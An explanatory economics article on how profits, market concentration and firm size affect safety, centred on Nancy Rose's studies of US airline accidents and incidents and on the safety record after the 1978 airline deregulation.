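# Profitability, market position and safety in airlines, other industries and frontier AI

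## How profits and market position could change a firm's safety effort

Economists who study accidents have long asked whether firms that earn more money or face fewer rivals have better safety records. The best-known evidence comes from US airlines, where Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found more accidents after low profits, mainly at smaller carriers. Studies of railroads, nuclear plants, mines and hospitals do not all agree. The question now also applies to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company with a secure lead might spend more on safety, or it might use its freedom for something else.

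Profitability, market concentration and size are often confused. Profitability is what a firm earns, usually measured by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs and before interest and tax. Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of the sales in a market. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Size is how big a firm is in revenue, staff or flights. Neither size nor a lack of competitors guarantees profit, and a firm can be profitable without either. A rural hospital with no competitor for a hundred miles can lose money every year, a huge airline can go bankrupt, and a small restaurant on a crowded street can do very well. Concentration also doesn't guarantee a secure market position, one that rivals are unlikely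 to take away soon, because two firms can hold a whole market and still be at constant risk of losing customers to each other.

*Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by the transport economist Ian Savage, models an airline's expected safety cost per flight as e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the level of safety, 1 − S is the probability of a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention and D is the damage that the airline has to pay for. Each further improvement in safety costs more as S approaches 1. The expected cost is lowest where a little more prevention costs as much as it saves in expected damage, or e′(S) = D. An airline may go above that level of safety if passengers will pay for it, but it has no reason to go below.

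Current profits are not part of that calculation, so a rich airline and a poor one with the same costs and passengers would choose the same S. Profits and rivals matter only if one of the assumptions behind it fails, and economists have proposed several ways this can happen.

### Financing constraints

A financing constraint is a shortage of cash or credit that makes a firm pass up spending that would pay for itself. Lenders know less than managers about what a project is worth, so they charge extra or refuse to lend. The firm's investment then rises and falls with its own cash.

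Safety spending is easy to cut when cash runs short. Savage points out that an airline pays for prevention now, while crashes come at random points in the future, and even a very careless airline may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. Savage also cites the aviation writer John Nance, who argued that airline vice presidents of maintenance found it hard to resist cuts after 1978 because nobody could quantify the risk that a particular cut added.

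More cash should improve safety only at firms that are short of cash, because a firm that already funds every worthwhile precaution has no reason to spend more on safety when it gets richer. Small firms usually find it harder to borrow, so the effect should appear mostly among them. Under this mechanism, market concentration affects safety only to the extent that it brings firms more cash.

### Limited liability

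The owners of a corporation can lose no more than they put into it. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects precautions. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and L the harm if one happens. The efficient level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets y smaller than L can pay only y. If it is risk-neutral, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead and takes too little care. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets is in the same position if its nuclear plant could cause losses in the billions.

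Suppose a $2 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $5 million in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 in expected losses, and it skips the precaution. The firm would come out ahead by buying it only if its assets exceeded $400 million.

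That is the outcome under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less than due care. Buying the precaution then frees the firm from liability, so it compares the $2 million cost with 1 percent of its assets and buys if it has at least $200 million. Liability insurance is only a limited remedy. Part of the premium covers losses that a judgment-proof firm would not have borne anyway, so the firm may rationally decline to buy insurance. And if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, coverage further weakens the incentive to take care.

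The incentive here depends on a firm's assets relative to the harm it could cause, so one good year does little. A firm near bankruptcy has the worst incentives. It can save on prevention today and leave the cost of a crash to its creditors and victims, or it may hope that the savings keep it operating until business improves. There is some evidence for this. A 1997 study of 120 Canadian airlines by Dionne and colleagues, as summarized by Savage, found worse safety at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Large size and accumulated wealth should help, up to a point. If the possible harm exceeds any company's assets, even a very profitable company remains judgment proof.

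### Reputation

Customers often cannot judge quality before they buy, so a firm can profit at least once by charging for high quality and delivering low quality. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a price above cost can prevent this even if no court enforces the promise. The firm earns this premium every year as long as customers trust it, and loses it permanently when they find out it has cheated. It maintains quality as long as the present value of the future premiums exceeds the one-off gain from cutting quality. With a constant premium of π a year, an interest rate r and a one-off gain G, the condition is π/r > G.

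If a firm earns a premium of $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, the premium is worth $100 million. That is more than a one-off saving of $60 million from cutting safety effort, so the firm maintains its effort. At $5 million a year, the premium is worth only $50 million and the firm cuts its effort. Doubling the interest rate has the same effect as halving the premium, because at 20 percent the $10 million premium is also worth only $50 million.

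This argument depends on expectations about the future. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since it has more to lose later. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to keep it honest in the final period, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn. The premium also doesn't require a monopoly. In their model, new firms enter freely and compete by sinking money into brand names and other assets that become worthless if customers leave. The premium then gives only a normal return on those assets, so a firm can have a lot to lose without showing unusual profits in its accounts.

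Klein and Leffler assume that all customers learn of a cut by the next period, but passengers cannot observe an airline's crash probability and may wait years for any sign of it. This delay weakens the threat of losing customers. If customers find out only after six years, the loss of that $100 million premium is worth about $56 million today, so the firm gains by making the cut to save $60 million. Even after a crash, the penalty may be small. Borenstein and Zimmerman, in a 1988 study that Savage reviews, found that a US airline lost about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand because of a crash. Savage adds that a few airlines with notoriously bad records have had to shrink or leave the market.

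A secure market position favors caution by making a firm's future profits larger and longer-lasting, which gives it more to lose from a disaster. But it can also weaken caution by leaving customers with no alternative, because a firm has much less reason to fear a disaster if it would keep its customers afterward.

### The opportunity cost of safety

Higher profit margins can make safety more expensive. Many precautions use the same hours, machines and people that make the product. An inspection stops the line, and a training day takes a crew off its shift. The opportunity cost of safety is the output, sales or lead time that a firm gives up for such precautions. If a plant makes 1,000 units a day and makes a $50 profit on each, a one-day shutdown for inspection costs it $50,000. If the price rises and the profit goes up to $200 a unit, the same shutdown costs $200,000, which gives managers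 a reason to put off the inspection even though the hazard hasn't changed.

This mechanism predicts that higher profits reduce safety, whereas a financing constraint predicts the opposite. A boom raises both output prices and cash, so to separate the two effects a researcher needs a firm that receives extra cash while its output price stays the same, or one that already had plenty of cash when its output price rose. The price effect should also be weak for precautions that do not interrupt production, such as better protective equipment.

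Rivals also affect this cost. A firm loses little by stopping for a week if its customers will wait, but much more if they will switch to a rival and stay there. By this reasoning, a firm with a secure market position should be more willing to pause, whatever its profit margin.

Dionne and colleagues found that, among smaller Canadian airlines, those with higher operating margins had more accidents. Opportunity cost is one possible explanation. Another is that spending less on maintenance raises both the margin and the risk of accidents, which fits their finding that small airlines with higher maintenance spending had fewer accidents. Any study that uses profits to explain safety has to account for this, because part of a firm's profit may be money it saved by spending less on safety.

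### Slack and the quiet life

Slack means resources beyond what a firm needs to survive. Managers may spend it on safety, but they may also spend it on growth, payouts to shareholders or making their own lives easier. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that a quiet life is the best benefit of having a monopoly.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers do when they face less pressure. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers often lose their jobs in such takeovers. Each law covered firms incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were, so the study could compare, for example, two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, both plants faced the same local economy,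 but only the Delaware firm's managers gained protection. This is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group.

In the protected plants, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar workers. Firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change. Productivity and the return on capital fell. The managers were apparently trying to avoid trouble rather than expand their firms.

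None of these outcomes is an accident rate, and they could imply either better or worse safety. A manager who wants peace with the workforce may well fix the hazards that workers complain about, but may also keep an old plant running long after it should have closed and be reluctant to fight the production department over a shutdown. Weak competition seems to contribute to these outcomes. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) found that operating performance fell after the laws only in industries with weak competition, where wages and overhead costs rose.

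The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Legal scholars objected that the laws added little because a company's board could already block a hostile bidder with a "poison pill", which dilutes the bidder's stake by issuing rights to the other shareholders. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) showed that many results depend on the surrounding law and on the defenses that firms already had, but still found some effects. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) reworked Karpoff and Wittry's firm-level tests with newer statistical methods and found little sign of any reliable effect. Baker's tests used company accounts, while Bertrand and Mullainathan had data on individual plants, so his tests do not settle whether the laws affected wages and plant closures. It remains plausible that managers protected from takeovers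 choose a quiet life, but this has not been established.

### Quality for the marginal buyer

Even a monopolist with plenty of cash, full liability and hard-working managers may choose the wrong level of quality. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence traced this to prices, which contain no information about how much most buyers value quality. The monopolist considers its marginal buyer, the one who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. If P(x, q) is the price at which it can sell x units of quality q, a small improvement brings in x × ∂P/∂q, the marginal buyer's valuation of the improvement multiplied by all the units sold. Buyers as a group gain the *average* valuation multiplied by the same number of units.

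Suppose a monopolist has 1,000 customers and a safety feature would cost it $8,000 in total. The marginal buyer values the feature at $5 and the average buyer at $12. The firm can raise its price by only $5 without losing anyone, which brings in $5,000, so it leaves out a feature worth $12,000 to its customers. If the marginal buyer instead valued the feature at $12 and the average buyer at $5, the firm would collect $12,000 and install a feature worth only $5,000 to its customers. A monopoly can therefore provide too much quality or too little. Sibly (2008) likewise concludes from Spence's work that the profit-maximizing level of quality has no unambiguous relation to the efficient level.

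The answer is clearer when a regulator fixes the price. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) cites Spence's result that a price-regulated monopoly supplies too little quality. It cannot charge more for an improvement, and it has few customers to win from other firms. These arguments concern harm to buyers who can recognize a safer product. Harm to bystanders does not affect what buyers will pay, so the market does not reward a firm for preventing it, whether or not the firm has rivals.

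### The same argument about banks

Economists have argued over much of this in banking, where the harm is bank failure. A bank's charter, its license to operate, is worth more when the law or a lack of rivals limits competition, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Michael Keeley, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), argued that valuable charters had made American bank owners cautious, and that growing competition had made the charters less valuable and the owners less cautious. In Keeley's data, banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this leaves out the borrowers. Banks with few rivals charge more for loans, and borrowers with heavier repayments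 take bigger gambles and default more often, so concentration can make banks less safe. Keeley's argument works if the owner with the valuable position controls the risk, but is weaker if the owner's pricing pushes other people into taking it.

### Counting rare harms

Testing these ideas requires a measure of safety, but the disasters people care about most are too rare to provide one. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years. Researchers therefore count less serious events. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial aircraft damage, while an incident is a hazardous event that causes none of these. Rose's airlines had about three accidents per million departures in 1980–86 and 87 incidents per million in 1981–86.

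Incidents are much more common than accidents, so a year's count of them is better evidence of how safe an airline is. At about 3 accidents per million departures, an airline with 300,000 departures a year would expect 0.9 accidents. If accidents happen independently, its chance of having none in a year is e^(−0.9), or about 41 percent. If the airline became twice as dangerous, it would expect 1.8 accidents and still have about a 17 percent chance of a year with none. One year's accidents are therefore weak evidence of whether its risk has doubled. Its expected incidents, however, would rise from 26 to 52, and chance alone would almost never produce an increase that large.

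Counting lesser events assumes that they have the same causes as serious ones. Rose thought this likely for fatal and nonfatal airline accidents. The assumption is weaker for refineries and nuclear plants, where sprained ankles and explosions have little in common. Air traffic controllers' mistakes, which airlines can do little about, cause a larger share of incidents than of accidents. What counts as a hazard is also partly a matter of opinion, and regulators have trouble detecting hazards that nobody reports. Rose warned that a safety-conscious airline may look worse than a careless one because it reports a larger share of its incidents. If profitable airlines also keep better records, incident counts will understate how much profits improve safety. If struggling airlines report everything because inspectors are watching them closely, the counts will overstate it.

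## Nancy Rose's evidence on US airline profits and accidents, 1957 to 1986

Before 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled US airlines' routes and fares. The earliest tests of whether poorer airlines were less safe used records from those years. The economist Devra Golbe, who ran one of the tests, noted that in theory a change in profit could move safety either way, as Moses and Savage (1990) recount in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*.

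In 1979 David Graham and Marianne Bowes reported to the Board on whether airlines' finances affected their accident rates, maintenance spending and service complaints. Golbe's 1986 study covered 11 domestic trunk airlines (the big carriers that had long flown the main routes) in 1963–66 and 1967–70. Neither study found much sign that low profits harmed safety. According to Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991), profitable airlines in Golbe's data had slightly more accidents, but chance could easily explain the difference.

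These studies may have missed a real effect because they covered so few accidents. Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel (1979), in *Airline Safety*, found that the accident records of US domestic airlines differed less than luck alone would produce. Either the airlines were about equally safe, or their accidents were too rare to reveal the differences.

The General Accounting Office's 1988 report to Congress, *Aviation Safety*, found as many studies that showed at least a weak link between airlines' finances and safety as studies that showed none. One study that found a link used federal inspections of 303 airlines from 1984, but only 59 of those airlines had financial data for the right period.

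Rose (1987) also found a weak link between airline profitability and safety in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, a conference paper that became a book chapter in 1989. She first compared the industry's average operating margin in each year with accidents in the following year, up to 1984. Higher margins went with slightly more accidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The test was weak because it had fewer than thirty data points and averaged away differences between airlines.

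Rose then divided 31 individual airlines into high-profit and low-profit groups. The high-profit group had significantly fewer accidents per departure in 1965–69 and 1980–83, but significantly more in 1955–59. In the other periods the groups did not differ significantly. In Rose's basic regression, a rise in margin from zero to 10 percent was associated with about 3 percent fewer accidents, but the standard error was almost as large as the estimate. A standard error measures how far off an estimate is likely to be by chance, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out zero. Some versions of the regression met that standard. Among local service airlines, however, higher profits were associated with more accidents.

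Surprisingly, in five of six periods, airlines that spent less on maintenance per mile had half to two-thirds the accident rate of those that spent more. Rose suspected that international airlines, which had high maintenance bills and high accident rates, explained part of this. Older aircraft could also raise both maintenance spending and accident rates. Maintenance spending is therefore a poor measure of safety effort, and Rose left it out of the 1990 model.

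### Modeling rare accidents

For her 1990 paper, Rose assembled data on 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Eleven of them left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or acquisitions, and nine began scheduled interstate service after 1978. The data cover 726 carrier-years (one airline in one year) and about 980 accidents.

The 1987 regressions had used the logarithm of the accident rate, which does not exist for a year without accidents. They also assumed that the rate was equally noisy at every airline, although one extra accident changes a small airline's rate much more than a large one's. The 1990 paper instead used the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Its model is

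E(n) = D × exp(Xβ),

where n is an airline's accidents in a year, D is its departures in thousands, X is a list of its characteristics and β is the list of their coefficients. The exponential keeps the predicted accident rate above zero. It also makes each effect proportional: if a characteristic with coefficient b rises by a small amount d, the accident rate changes by roughly 100 × b × d percent.

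The characteristics include the previous year's operating margin, average flight length, the airline's accumulated flying experience, the share of its flights that are international, and whether the airline is an Alaskan carrier. The model also includes a separate effect for each calendar year, to account for anything that changed for all airlines at once, such as better aircraft or new air traffic control equipment.

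The Poisson model assumes that the variance of accident counts equals their mean, and its standard errors would be misleading if the counts varied more than that. Rose tested this assumption and could not reject it. Airlines with more accidents than expected in one year did tend slightly to have more than expected in the next, so the standard errors may be a little too small.

Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents reduce profit in the year they happen, through repairs, damage claims, higher insurance premiums and lost passengers. A same-year comparison could therefore show a link even if profits had no effect on safety. Cuts in training or maintenance also take time to cause accidents. Rose tried longer lags and moving averages, but could not separate their effects with the data.

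### The size of the effect

The coefficient on the previous year's margin is −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A rise in margin of one sample standard deviation, 7.6 percentage points, corresponds to about 7.4 percent fewer accidents (−0.969 × 0.076 = −0.074). For an airline with the sample's average rate in 1981–86, accidents would fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. An airline with 300,000 departures a year would avoid about one accident every 13 years.

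The estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, so it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same rise in margin runs from about 14 percent fewer accidents to slightly under 1 percent more. In the 1991 review, Rose estimated more than 15 percent fewer fatal accidents for a 5-point rise in margin, compared with about 5 percent fewer accidents of all kinds. But the sample had only about 120 fatal accidents, so the estimate for fatal accidents is much less certain.

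Operating conditions mattered more to accident rates than profits did. Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. Airlines whose average flight was 350 miles longer had 28 percent more accidents per departure, and foreign flights were about 35 percent riskier than domestic ones.

An effect this small is hard to detect. If two groups of airlines flew equally often and their accident rates differed by 7 percent, a researcher would need about 3,000 accidents to be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. Rose had about a third as many. The regression came close to statistical significance because it also used the much larger gaps in margin between very good and very bad years. When Rose analyzed the years before and after deregulation separately, the coefficient stayed negative but its standard error doubled.

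William Evans found a nearly identical but less precise estimate in a 1989 manuscript on 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987. This only partly confirms Rose's result, because the study extended her analysis and covered much of the same period. Evans also compared accidents with the same year's margin, so accidents that reduced profits could explain some of the link.

### Comparing each airline with itself

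Profitable airlines could be safer even if profits had no effect on safety. Some airlines may have skilled managers who both make money and avoid crashes. Or an airline that has invested in safety for many years may earn more because passengers are willing to pay for it.

Rose tested for such lasting differences with fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time. In effect, each airline gets its own constant a, and the model becomes

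E(n) = D × exp(a + Xβ).

The method takes an airline's total number of accidents over the whole period as given and considers only the years in which they happened. The share expected in year t is

D_t exp(X_t β) / Σ_s D_s exp(X_s β),

where the sum runs over all the airline's years. The constant a multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels out. Anything that made an airline safer or more dangerous throughout the period therefore has no influence on the estimate.

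Suppose an airline flew equally often in two years, but its margin in the year before one of them was 7.6 percentage points lower than in the year before the other. With a coefficient of −0.969 and everything else equal, about 52 percent of its accidents over those two years should occur in the year following the lower margin and 48 percent in the year following the higher one.

With fixed effects, the estimated effect of the margin became larger and more precise. Permanently better management cannot explain this result, which is the paper's best evidence that profits affect safety. But fixed effects do not remove causes that change over time within an airline. A new chief executive might repair both the finances and the safety program, and a badly planned expansion might damage both. If some profits came from skimping on maintenance, however, the estimate would understate any safety benefit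 of higher profits.

### Small and large airlines

Rose then grouped the airlines by average annual departures and estimated a separate profit effect for each group. The six large carriers were American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World, United and USAir. The small ones included the Alaskan and Hawaiian carriers and newcomers such as Midway and New York Air. Rose lacked adequate data on commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft on short routes, so even the small carriers in her sample were fairly big for the industry.

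The table gives the coefficients on the previous year's margin, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative coefficient means higher margins were associated with fewer accidents or incidents.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of airlines in the accident data | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Average departures a year | under 75,000 | 75,000 to 225,000 | over 225,000 |
| Accidents, without airline fixed effects* | −2.04 (1.19) | −0.44 (0.70) | 0.17 (0.73) |
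| Accidents, with airline fixed effects | −2.78 (0.94) | −1.80 (0.64) | −0.69 (0.58) |
| Incidents, 1981–86, with airline fixed effects | −4.19 (0.46) | −2.72 (0.16) | 0.73 (0.14) |

*This version uses a smooth time trend instead of separate year effects.

For small airlines, the accident coefficients range from about −2.0 to −2.8. With fixed effects, a 10-percentage-point rise in margin is associated with about 24 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 16 percent fewer at medium ones and 7 percent fewer at large ones. The estimate for large airlines could easily be due to chance, and it is close to zero without fixed effects.

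The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. In the basic model, Rose's test of whether size made any difference gave a statistic of 5.65, well below the 9.49 needed to reject equality at the 5 percent level. The accident data suggest that profits matter more at small airlines but do not establish it.

If the pattern is real, it helps explain the earlier results. Golbe studied only trunk airlines, where the effect seems weakest. An effect confined to small carriers would also not show up in the industry-wide comparison, because on average the six large airlines had more departures than all fifteen small ones together.

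The transport economists Moses and Savage called the support for the financial-pressure argument "very slim" in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (1988), their summary of the conference where Rose presented the 1987 paper. They repeated that judgment in a 1990 review, which drew on Rose's work from before the final paper, and added that the evidence was confined to smaller carriers.

### What the incident reports add

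Incidents are far more common than accidents, so Rose used them for a more precise test. The data covered 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, or 137 carrier-years, and the model included fixed effects for airlines and years. Small airlines had an average operating margin of about −1 percent in this period, while medium and large ones averaged about 2 percent.

A 5-point rise in margin was associated with about 20 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 10 to 12 percent fewer at medium ones. At large airlines it was associated with about 4 percent more incidents, and up to 7 percent more when Rose added other financial measures. This time Rose could reject the hypothesis that the relationship was the same for all three sizes. The test statistic was 10.94, just above the 10.6 needed at the 0.5 percent significance level.

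The incident estimates are probably less precise than their standard errors imply. In one version, Rose added interest coverage, a firm's earnings before interest and tax divided by its interest payments. The coefficients for all three size groups were more than three times their standard errors. Yet a joint test could not reject the hypothesis that all three were zero, which is hard to reconcile with such small standard errors.

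The Poisson assumption may also not hold for incidents. Rose reported a check on the scatter of accidents but not of incidents, which may come in bursts when an airline or regulator starts paying more attention to them. If the variance of incidents were twice what the model assumes, the test statistic for equality would fall to about 5.5, slightly below the 5 percent threshold of 5.99. The link at small and medium airlines is more credible because it has the same direction in the accident data, but its exact size and the contrast with large airlines are less certain.

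The quality of the reports is also a problem. Rose's counts came from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) database that GAO had examined. Individual inspectors supplied the reports, and the database's manager said that nobody effectively checked them and that some contained obvious errors. The reports covered events as different as a loss of cabin pressure and a landing in weather below the permitted minimum.

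Counts of reported incidents can be badly misleading. Other things equal, international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as domestic flights, although the accident data suggested they were more dangerous. Rose thought underreporting was at least part of the explanation, since the FAA had less information about events outside US airspace.

Fixed effects remove an airline's permanent reporting habits, and year effects remove changes that affect everyone's reports equally. Neither corrects for reporting that changes with an airline's profits. Rose thought struggling airlines were more likely to underreport, which would bias the results against the finding for small and medium airlines.

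But closer inspection of struggling airlines could also have created the finding, and GAO noted that the FAA considered an airline's finances when deciding whether to inspect it more intensively. The accident data are less precise, but they are better evidence of a real link because serious injuries and badly damaged aircraft are hard to conceal.

Reporting could also explain the odd result at large airlines, which may report incidents more thoroughly in profitable years, when they have more staff and money to do so. Their accidents did not clearly rise after profitable years, so there is little reason to conclude that higher profits made these airlines more dangerous.

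### Why profits might matter less at large airlines

One of Rose's explanations is that financing constraints are weaker at large airlines, which can borrow more easily or draw on larger reserves. The incident data do not clearly support this. If a lack of cash were the problem, small airlines with more cash should have had fewer incidents. Rose measured available cash by working capital, which is short-term assets minus short-term debts, as a share of total assets. At a given operating margin, a 10-point rise in working capital went with about 40 percent more reported incidents at small airlines. Higher interest coverage also went with more incidents at these airlines. At medium airlines, higher values of both measures went with fewer incidents, as expected. Rose found the mixed results difficult to interpret.

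Another possible explanation is that the FAA inspects large carriers more strictly, which would leave them less freedom than small carriers to cut safety when profits fall. Inspectors were scarce in these years. Moses and Savage cite a calculation that their number fell from four per airline in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and an FAA official admitted that routine inspections mostly did not happen. But Rose had no data on how inspectors divided their time between large and small airlines. Evans's results also complicate this explanation. Rose calculated from them that airlines that entered the market after deregulation had an accident rate only about 44 percent of the rate for established carriers, other things equal. Evans suggested that regulators had watched the newcomers more closely, which would mean that oversight did not simply increase with size.

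Rose also pointed out that a large airline's accident record is better evidence of its safety than a small airline's. At three accidents per million departures, an airline with 500,000 departures a year should have about 15 accidents in ten years, and one with 50,000 should have one or two. If both became twice as dangerous, the large airline's total would rise to about 30, which insurers and regulators would notice. The small airline's total would rise to about three, which could easily be bad luck. A small airline can therefore cut safety with less risk to its reputation.

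Rose noted in her 1987 paper that failing airlines usually left the industry through a merger or acquisition rather than liquidation. A crash would lower the price a buyer would pay, so the owners of a failing airline may be less tempted to gamble with safety than it seems.

The 1990 data could not separate these explanations. Rose suggested studying safety investments directly, along with other kinds of service quality. If a shortage of money causes airlines to neglect safety, their spending on it should fall before their accidents rise.

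### Market power and deregulation

Rose's model includes no measure of market share or of the number of rivals on an airline's routes. Rose grouped airlines by size using only their departures, so the weaker effect of profits at large carriers is not evidence on whether market power makes airlines safer. It also doesn't show that large airlines were safer than small ones, because it concerns how much accident rates changed with profits. In the accident models, underlying accident rates did not differ significantly between the size groups.

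Moses and Savage point out that some airlines lost money even under regulation, which protected them from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board readily granted fare increases when costs rose or profits fell, but it based them on the industry's average performance, so a weaker airline could still make a loss.

Rose did not take a position on whether deregulation was a good idea. Settling that from her results would require knowing how much deregulation changed airline profits and whether the earlier level of safety was too low, too high or about right. Her model cannot measure the change in profits, because its year effects absorb any change that affected all airlines equally. Accident rates kept falling after 1978, so any harm from lower profits was too small to reverse the long-term improvement. Smaller carriers seemed to respond more strongly to a fall in profits, and Rose suggested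 that the FAA could use this pattern to decide where to direct additional safety enforcement.

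## US airlines since deregulation

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which took effect in stages up to 1983, let US airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. New airlines entered the market, and several old ones went bankrupt. If competition leads airlines to cut corners on safety, accidents should have become more common after 1978, or at least declined more slowly than before.

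### Accident rates after 1978

Flying continued to get safer. In her 1991 review, Rose cites estimates by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents per departure stayed close to their 1955–77 trend, though slightly above it in 1987–90.

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, used data up to 1996 and found a less reassuring pattern. Deaths per passenger-mile kept falling until a run of five very deadly crashes in 1994–96. They fell partly because the average trip became 20 percent longer, while most of the risk comes during takeoff and landing. Accidents per departure had fallen by about 8 percent a year in the 1970s but roughly leveled off after 1980, and by 1996 they were well above the 1960–78 trend. Even so, Savage's regressions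 on the full period showed no significant break in the trend after deregulation.

Savage thinks accident rates stopped improving after deregulation because aviation technology changed little. The large gains of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and in 1996 airlines were still flying Boeing 727s and DC-9s under much the same control system as in 1980. Critics who blamed deregulation would have to show that regulated airlines would have replaced these jets sooner and that the replacements were safer. Savage doubts both, since falling fuel prices gave any airline a reason to keep its older jets. His view is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed under regulation after 1978.

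The causes of accidents are more informative than the overall trend. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose reviews, classified accidents by the event that started them. Between the 1970s and 1979–85, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent, but their rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. If airlines had been skimping dangerously on maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failure should have declined less than those with other causes.

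Mark Kennet studied maintenance more directly, using the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The sample is small, and shutdowns are only one kind of hazard, but the result fits Oster and Zorn's. Airlines had apparently found maintenance they could cut without making engines less reliable, so a drop in maintenance alone does not show that safety got worse.

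Competition might also harm safety by bringing in inexperienced airlines. Barnett and Higgins put the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines in 1979–86, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the new airlines had only three crashes that killed passengers, each at a different airline. Most studies that also counted nonfatal accidents found that the new airlines of the early 1980s had no worse records than established ones.

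The next group of new airlines did have a higher rate of accidents and incidents in 1991–95, at 7.6 per 100,000 departures compared with 5.1 for established jet airlines, by Savage's count. However, their pilots broke fewer flight rules, and Savage did not adjust for where the airlines flew. Inexperience could plausibly explain any difference, since Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and incidents. If so, the added risk comes from being new and would exist even if the new airlines were making good profits.

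### Safety rules that stayed in force

None of this shows what airlines would do without a safety regulator, because the 1978 act removed control over fares and routes but the FAA continued to certify airlines, pilots and aircraft and to set minimum standards. An airline that wanted to save money could legally cut only what it did beyond those standards. Savage points out in his work on safety competition that a minimum standard also narrows the differences between airlines by removing the least safe options. A link between profits and accidents that is weak under such rules could therefore be much stronger without them.

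In 1978, just as competition increased, the FAA also introduced stricter requirements for pilots, training, maintenance and equipment at commuter airlines. Passenger deaths per million boardings on these airlines fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Rose thought the new rules had a dramatic effect. Savage attributes more of the improvement to growing traffic, which led commuter airlines to replace small piston-engine aircraft with larger turboprops. Both changes coincided with deregulation, so they could have hidden any harm that competition did to safety.

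Enforcement was much weaker than the rules. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA's staff kept shrinking until 1984. Savage considers surveillance in those years clearly inadequate, yet the accident data show nothing unusual. Perhaps most airlines followed the rules even when nobody was checking, or perhaps the country was lucky. Savage doubts that anyone will ever know how close the country came to a rise in accidents.

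Oversight was still poor in the 1990s. In 1996 a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, a new low-fare airline, caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. Reports of maintenance irregularities led ValuJet to suspend operations, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired. In a report that year, the GAO listed 31 of its earlier reports, all from 1985 onward, that had criticized the FAA's inspection programs.

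### Lives lost in the air and saved on the road

Savage also estimated how many deaths deregulation caused and prevented each year.

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths a year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Jet airlines under financial stress | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft in place of jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |
| Net effect | −193 to −298 |

The first three rows add up to between 9 and 12 extra deaths a year in aviation. More than half of these come from the use of commuter aircraft on routes that jets had served, so they do not depend on any airline lowering its safety standards. The difference in risk between commuter and jet service was also smaller than the raw accident rates suggest, because commuter flights made fewer intermediate stops and so had fewer takeoffs and landings per trip.

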